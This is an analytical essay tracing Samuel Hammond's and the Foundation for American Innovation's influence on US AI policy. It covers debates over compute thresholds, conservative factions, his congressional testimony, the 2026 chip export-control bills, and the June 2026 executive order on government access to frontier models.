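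Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes Hammond's policy more thoroughly, though he was not replying to him. In March 2024, two months before the theses, Thierer told a House subcommittee that freedom to innovate should remain the default in American technology policy. Under this approach, often called permissionless innovation, companies may build and release products without prior approval, and the government intervenes when a product causes harm. He wanted lawmakers to judge the outputs of AI systems and not regulate their inputs, which include training compute. He also argued that the Biden order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950s law meant to encourage production, to restrain it.

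Hammond defends the act by arguing that disclosures give the government useful options when nobody knows how soon dangerous capabilities will arrive. That is a reason to want the reports, but it does not answer the legal objection that this statute does not authorize them. Thierer's rule of judging outcomes works well when a court or regulator can remedy the harm afterwards, but much less well for an engineered pandemic.

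Thierer and Hammond also see existing agencies differently. Thierer cites 436 federal departments as evidence that the government can already handle AI sector by sector, though he concedes that some may be overregulating. Hammond sees the older rules that such agencies enforce as the main obstacle to adopting AI. Both want to avoid a patchwork of state laws, and the gap between them on federal oversight later narrowed. In his testimony for the September 2025 House hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer (2025) asked Congress to block state regulation of frontier labs and leave the safety of their models to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more authority and money if needed. He was also open to new federal transparency requirements. These proposals go much less far than the Defense Production Act, but they do treat frontier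 models as a special case. Thierer remained wary of federal power, and in June 2026 the R Street Institute published his essay "The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence".

### From thresholds to companies

Even people who want to single out the labs disagree about how to identify them. The Biden order required reports on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes it as the first working example of a compute threshold. Ball explains in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that the order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained on DNA or RNA, while the EU's general threshold is 10^25. He argues that compute is a cost, which developers have every reason to cut even without a law. As they learn to use compute more efficiently, models can become more capable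 without crossing the threshold.

In the thread with Hammond, Ball had made the opposite complaint, that 10^26 was a made-up number and the government should raise it over time. Raising the threshold would spare ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, but it would also exempt more models that are efficient and dangerous. Both complaints are reasons not to write any fixed number into law, but they are weaker objections to Hammond's position, because he supported the threshold only as a temporary measure.

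Defending compute thresholds does not require sharing Hammond's politics. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written after California Governor Gavin Newsom questioned whether cost and computation were the right test, calls thresholds the best available tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation. Hammond reasons the same way, but the article makes the case independently.

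Ball (2025) then proposed an alternative in a paper he co-wrote for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) before joining the White House science office. Rules for frontier AI would apply to a company once its annual spending on AI research, or on computing, passed a certain amount. They would mostly cover how the company runs itself, more than particular models or uses. A lab could not escape the rules by training one model cheaply, but a small company with a dangerous model could, as could a foreign developer that releases its model for anyone to download.

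Ball's proposal is closer to Hammond's position than it appears from the argument over thresholds. Hammond recommends compute thresholds as a way to "pick out the AGI labs", so he was already using compute as a rough test of which companies matter. Ball proposes a different test to identify the same companies. Ball's paper argues against model-based and use-based regulation in general and does not rely on Hammond's text.

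Ball was an outside critic before he joined FAI, where he went after serving as a lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan. He was working there by September 2025, when Robert Wiblin interviewed him. He and Hammond were on good terms before the move. In *Let's Talk About AI X-Risk*, Ball credited "the wonderful Sam Hammond" with a point about how language models resemble human language processing. He still argued in the interview that thresholds would age poorly, so FAI has employed people on both sides of the question.

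By then Ball put the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at 80 to 90%. He said that the nation-state depends on a balance between labor and capital that technology made possible and AI could upset. This is very close to Hammond's claim that liberal democratic capitalism is a "technologically-contingent equilibrium", though the resemblance doesn't show that Ball got the idea from him. Ball drew a more cautious lesson from it, that early regulation could lock the country into a bad arrangement. Yet he had come to support California's SB 53, the successor to a bill he had opposed, because the new reasoning models impressed him. Here he was more willing to accept a state law than Hammond was in his theses.

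### Allies and shared opponents

Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell's *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* (2026) divides the right into four groups: technology accelerationists, populists, a pro-family coalition and national security conservatives. It places libertarians with the accelerationists. It mentions neither Hammond nor FAI, and Hammond does not fit neatly into any of the four groups.

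Hammond agrees with the libertarians about deregulation and state laws, and with technology investors about spreading AI quickly and staying ahead of China. He disagrees with both when they treat oversight of the labs as a threat to those aims. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a $100 million political fund, Leading the Future, to campaign against strict AI safeguards. In June 2026, after the government had delayed or restricted access to several new models, Trump's former AI czar David Sacks warned that the country was abandoning a winning strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. His warning was aimed at the White House, so Srinivasan's post remains a clearer example of an accelerationist criticizing Hammond by name.

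The China hawks share more of Hammond's conclusions. Like Hammond, Senator Josh Hawley wants to restrict China's access to American chips, but his proposed ban on AI trade and investment with China goes further. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told Mitchell that the country needs transparency and accountability from the technology elite, but not so much regulation that it loses to China. Mahmood's position is probably the closest to Hammond's of those in Mitchell's article.

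Hammond and the populists mainly share an opponent, the accelerationists, who both he and Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's chief strategist, think have the stronger lobby. In the theses, Hammond credits Bannon with believing that the singularity is near and a serious existential risk. But Bannon complained to Mitchell that AI is shutting young people out of professional jobs, whereas Hammond expects demand for labor to rise. Joe Allen, the author of a book against transhumanism, wants the states to "throw sand in the gears" of the AI companies, while Hammond wants them to leave AI safety to Washington and experiment with lighter regulation.

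Social conservatives start from the family, and American Affairs' *Beyond Safetyism* (August 2025) proposes keeping children off chatbots unless a parent or teacher consents. The essay treats rogue superintelligence as too speculative a starting point and attributes most of the present harm to interfaces that flatter users and imitate friendship. It therefore leaves the vertical axis for later and restricts one part of the horizontal axis, the reverse of what Askonas and Hammond had proposed in the same journal two years earlier. The two programs are compatible, since a government could both keep children off chatbots and inspect the labs. They also share a diagnosis. The 2025 essay blames a weakened American state for leaving the AI race to private companies, and attacks "permissionless innovation" as a slogan now justified by fear of China.

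Senator Marsha Blackburn has tried to unite the factions with a single federal rulebook for AI. Tim Estes, whose company makes AI products for children's online safety, told Mitchell that everyone in the Trump coalition except the big technology donors could support it. Hammond would welcome one federal standard instead of many state ones, but protections for "children, creators, conservatives, and communities" would require Congress to adopt the use-based regulation he distrusts.

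During 2026 the debate went beyond what Hammond had asked for. The Civitas Institute, a right-of-center research institute in Texas, wrote that a White House that had wanted "AI everywhere, now" was considering reviewing models before release, and that one senior adviser had suggested a process like the Food and Drug Administration's. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner called the change "a textbook overcorrection". Hammond had told Ball in 2024 that he did not want formal pre-approval, and drug approval is his usual example of a regulatory process that he says AI will make obsolete.

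## What can be traced in Washington policy

Hammond has testified to Congress, trained policy staff and lobbied House leaders, and this access is fairly easy to document. There is much less evidence that officials took words or ideas from him. Some federal policy now resembles what he proposed, but this is weak evidence of his influence, because other people had proposed similar things and events were pushing the government in the same direction.

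### The 2023 testimony

On December 6, 2023, Hammond testified on the Biden administration's AI policy before the House Oversight subcommittee for cybersecurity, information technology and government innovation. *Written Testimony of Samuel Hammond* (Hammond, 2023) names *Second Best* in two footnotes. It cites the first part of "AI and Leviathan" for his research on AI's "second order effects" on institutions, and another post, "Why AGI is closer than you think", when discussing the companies trying to build AGI.

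Much of the argument came from the essays too. Hammond recast their criticism of a blind spot in AI safety debates as the "Horseless Carriage Fallacy", the mistake of thinking that the car merely replaced the horse-drawn carriage and changed nothing else. He reused the example of AI lawyers flooding the courts and added others closer to the subcommittee's work. He said that AI agents would soon file and appeal freedom of information requests automatically, and that an agency could receive so many that it stopped functioning, like a website under a denial-of-service attack. The Food and Drug Administration approves about 50 new drug molecules in a typical year, and he doubted that it could handle 500, let alone 50,000. In all these examples, people are using AI as intended, but on a scale that agencies never planned for.

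But Hammond left out the essays' darkest predictions, that the country might have to choose between a panopticon and a failing state, and that private companies would probably take over much of what government does. He warned the subcommittee of "ubiquitous system failure", but presented it as something Congress could prevent by making agencies adopt AI faster, approving common AI services once for the whole government, and redesigning agencies "from the ground up".

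Since software can now read most of an agency's work, Hammond suggested that it could report to Congress on that work in close to real time, an idea he called "Inspector General-GPT". The proposal makes a benefit of cheap monitoring, which "AI and Leviathan" treats as the main source of danger. It fits the railroad and telegraph study in his essay better than his forecast of a shrinking state does. He also said that the goal was to make federal employees more productive, not to downsize the workforce as such.

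Hammond took a position on the frontier labs that he put more bluntly in the theses five months later. He said using the Defense Production Act to require safety tests might be controversial but was warranted where models posed real risks to national security. He supported the threshold of 10^26 operations because it covered the few companies pursuing AGI and almost no one else. He admitted that dangerous abilities do not always come with more compute, and noted that the commerce secretary could update the criteria. He also asked Congress to watch for "mission creep" in a rule that made cloud providers identify foreign customers who trained powerful models.

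None of this can have shaped the Biden order, which was already more than five weeks old. Hammond had made one earlier attempt to influence policy, in July 2023, when he responded to a public request by sending the White House science office a comment on national AI strategy. The comment could have influenced the order, but anyone could submit one, and Hammond's agreement with parts of the order does not show that its drafters used his comment.

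### Project 2025 and the fellowship

Hammond's link to Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's plan for the policies and staff of the next Republican administration, rests on his own statement. In his 2024 essay making the case for Trump to effective altruists, he described himself as a participant on the project's AI policy committee. There is no obvious reason to doubt him, since Trump was publicly disowning the project at the time and Hammond had little reason to invent a connection to it.

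Hammond did not say what the committee recommended or what he contributed. Membership gave him some useful access to people who hoped to staff the administration, but evidence linking the committee to a decision is missing.

A fellowship gave Hammond a more regular audience. In April 2025 Astral Codex Ten carried a notice that he and FAI were launching a six-week conservative AI policy fellowship for policy professionals in Washington. The Foundation for American Innovation (2026) told supporters in a quarterly letter that the program had grown to eight weeks, part-time, by its second round. The 20 fellows came from think tanks, government, industry and academia, and heard from experts on subjects including compute governance, AI's energy needs and its effects on society.

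FAI also helps run a network of almost 40 people from the executive branch, Congress, think tanks and industry. It does this with the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology experts in government. The network's members attend off-the-record dinners with senior figures in AI policy.

Over time these programs could matter more than any testimony, because congressional staff and agency officials do much of the drafting. The programs' influence is also much harder to trace, because a fellow who later writes a clause on lab oversight may have got the idea from Hammond, another speaker, or the news.

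The same letter contains better evidence of policy influence. In it, the Foundation for American Innovation reported that Tennessee and New Jersey had adopted large parts of its framework for state permitting dashboards, Tennessee through an agency and New Jersey through an executive order. An outsider can check that claim by comparing the framework with the policies. Most of the successes in the letter concern energy and infrastructure, and the Foundation credits none of them to Hammond. For him, it lists a *Second Best* post on the divide between AI "empiricists and extrapolators", some speaking engagements, and commentary that included praise for a White House AI framework. A think tank writing to its supporters has every reason to claim what it can, so the omission is some evidence that his work had no comparable effect, although the letter covers only one quarter.

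### The export-control letter

On August 27, 2026, Hammond signed a letter to Speaker Mike Johnson and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise with officials of American Compass, a conservative economic policy group, and Heritage Action, the Heritage Foundation's advocacy arm. They asked for three bills to be included in the final fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026). All three had passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee easily. By early December, negotiators had settled on roughly the following terms.

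| Bill | House committee vote in 2026 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | 42–2 on January 21 | Bars sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months; gives Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | 42–0 on March 26 | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad |
| MATCH Act | 36–8 on April 22 | Restricts sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment; gives allies 150 days to align their own controls |

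The signatories got most of what they wanted, at least in the negotiations. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that House and Senate leaders agreed to add all three bills to the NDAA, and that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, signed off on December 3. Congress had not yet passed the defense bill. The negotiators had also softened the MATCH Act. It would require companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, to get American permission to service restricted equipment in China, rather than banning the work outright, as had been considered. The August letter had pointed approvingly to a "stronger version" of the bill in the Senate.

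It is harder to show that the letter helped. Senator Jim Banks had already secured a place for his AI OVERWATCH Act in the Senate's defense bill by mid-July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, described the move to include all three measures two days later. Hammond and his co-signers wrote six weeks after that, acknowledging that the Senate text reportedly contained the bills and asking the House to include them too. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

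Nvidia's troubles then gave Congress a much stronger reason to act. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole in the chip controls. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang. House investigators questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on December 1. Two days later, on the day Scott approved the bills, Huang told Scott's committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Senators of both parties pressed him about the smuggling, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Scott said the door to chip sales to China "must be locked."

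The lopsided committee votes earlier in the year came before both the scandal and the letter, so neither can explain them. If the letter had any effect, it was probably to show House leaders that conservative groups wanted the bills. Other conservatives opposed them. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, a column on the conservative site Townhall, argued for a defense bill that would protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry. With the right divided, Heritage Action's support for stricter controls may have been useful to Johnson and Scalise. FAI and American Compass have less influence with Republican members, so even if the letter helped, Hammond's signature may not have been the one that mattered.

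### Who borrowed from whom

An official quoting Hammond or using a phrase he coined would be better evidence than any of this. Aza Raskin has acknowledged borrowing from one of Hammond's talks, but he runs an advocacy group and is not an official. The footnotes in the 2023 testimony do not count because Hammond wrote them himself.

Dean Ball is the most plausible person to have brought Hammond's ideas into the executive branch, because he knew the theses well before he helped write Trump's AI Action Plan. But he had objected to the most distinctive of them, national security oversight of the labs, and many Republicans already wanted the deregulation that he and Hammond agreed on. The think tank's borrowing from the government is easier to document. The export-control letter quotes the Action Plan's call to deny adversaries advanced computing power and uses it to argue for stricter controls.

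The name of FAI's AI program is a cleaner test because the dates are public. Trump first announced an "AI Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that by October 4, 2026, it had become the "Super Intelligence Force", with Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. Trump had met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026), so any advice about the name could have come from several sources.

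FAI renamed its program "Super Intelligence Policy" on November 2, about four weeks later. Trump and FAI both spelled "super intelligence" as two words, though most writers on the subject make it one. An FAI newsletter had already used the two-word form on October 21, in the title of an article welcoming a US-China hotline.

Hammond does not mention Trump's force in the announcement. He argues that "artificial intelligence" is too broad a term because it covers chess engines and spam filters as well as agents that can work in large teams for weeks. He also argues that rules for such agents can't simply extend the last decade's arguments about social media algorithms. These are reasonable grounds for a new name, and he may well have held these views before October. He jokes about the change too, comparing it to the "Gulf of America" and offering a browser extension that replaces "AI" with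 "SI" on every page.

Still, when a Washington think tank adopts the president's phrase within a month, it is most likely following him. A reader who saw the two names without their dates could easily conclude the opposite, that Hammond's vocabulary had reached the White House. He may be trying to influence what the term means. If officials took his advice to keep superintelligence separate from ordinary software, the new label would apply only to the frontier systems that he has wanted the government to single out since 2023. A future order that defined the term that way would be worth comparing with his text.

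### The June 2026 order

Federal policy came closest to Hammond's views on lab oversight in June 2026, when Trump signed an executive order on access to new models. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the order called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

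Like the theses, the order concentrates on a few companies, treats their models as a matter of national security, and does not wait for Congress, but its mechanism is different. Hammond had defended compulsory reports, triggered by the size of a training run, that would tell the government about a model while its developer was still building it. The 2026 framework is voluntary and applies shortly before release. Unlike a rule tied to training, a rule tied to release would give officials no occasion to examine a powerful model that a lab kept for its own use.

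The government went much further than the order. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the White House asked OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Mythos 5 returned on a limited basis after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", as Axios reported. Both Anthropic models were back by July 1. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

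The written order therefore requires less of the labs than Hammond proposed. But the government's conduct that month went well beyond what he had described to Ball, which was oversight without formal pre-approval. Investors and executives complained to Axios about case-by-case decisions, and one founder warned that labs could game whatever benchmarks the government chose. A closer comparison will require details of the testing framework. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials were withholding them.

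The Biden reporting rules account for much of the similarity between Trump's order and Hammond's theses. Biden had already adopted the idea of using national security powers to learn what the labs were building when Hammond defended it. Anything Trump's order shares with the theses may therefore come from Biden's order, which federal officials had spent more than a year carrying out.

Alarm over Mythos explains the timing better than anything Hammond wrote. By June 2026, his theses had been public for two years and his argument had barely changed, but a model with Mythos's hacking abilities now existed. The administration would have had to decide what to do about that even if it had no interest in his newsletter.

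David Sacks, Trump's AI czar, had left by the time of the dispute and could object only from outside. His departure probably made the decision easier by reducing resistance within the White House, but it does not explain why officials wanted the restrictions. Hammond may have helped slightly by arguing for years, from inside the conservative movement, that oversight of a few labs was compatible with deregulating nearly everything else. If so, Mythos still had a larger effect on Republicans' views within a few months.

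### Decisions that went against him

The administration has also acted against positions that Hammond and his colleagues supported, which suggests that his influence over it is limited. Trump repealed the reporting rules that Hammond had praised to Congress. When the Defense Department moved to exclude Anthropic from federal contracting, two of Hammond's FAI colleagues filed a brief supporting the company's request for an emergency stay, arguing that Anthropic was entitled to the fair process Congress had laid down.

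On chips, the White House spent much of the term moving away from Hammond's advice to do "whatever it takes" to keep the American lead. In 2025 it backed Nvidia's successful effort to strip the GAIN AI Act, a similar export measure, from that year's defense bill. Banks told Huang at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his legislation. The administration also allowed, case by case, sales to China of the H200, which is one generation behind Blackwell. Hammond complained in his August letter that legal sales like these were worsening a shortage of chips for American and allied users while strengthening China.

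Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s in China, Faisal reports, though it still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in its latest quarter. The defense bill would give Congress 30 days to block a license rather than ban the H200 outright, so a future president could still try to sell such chips to China.
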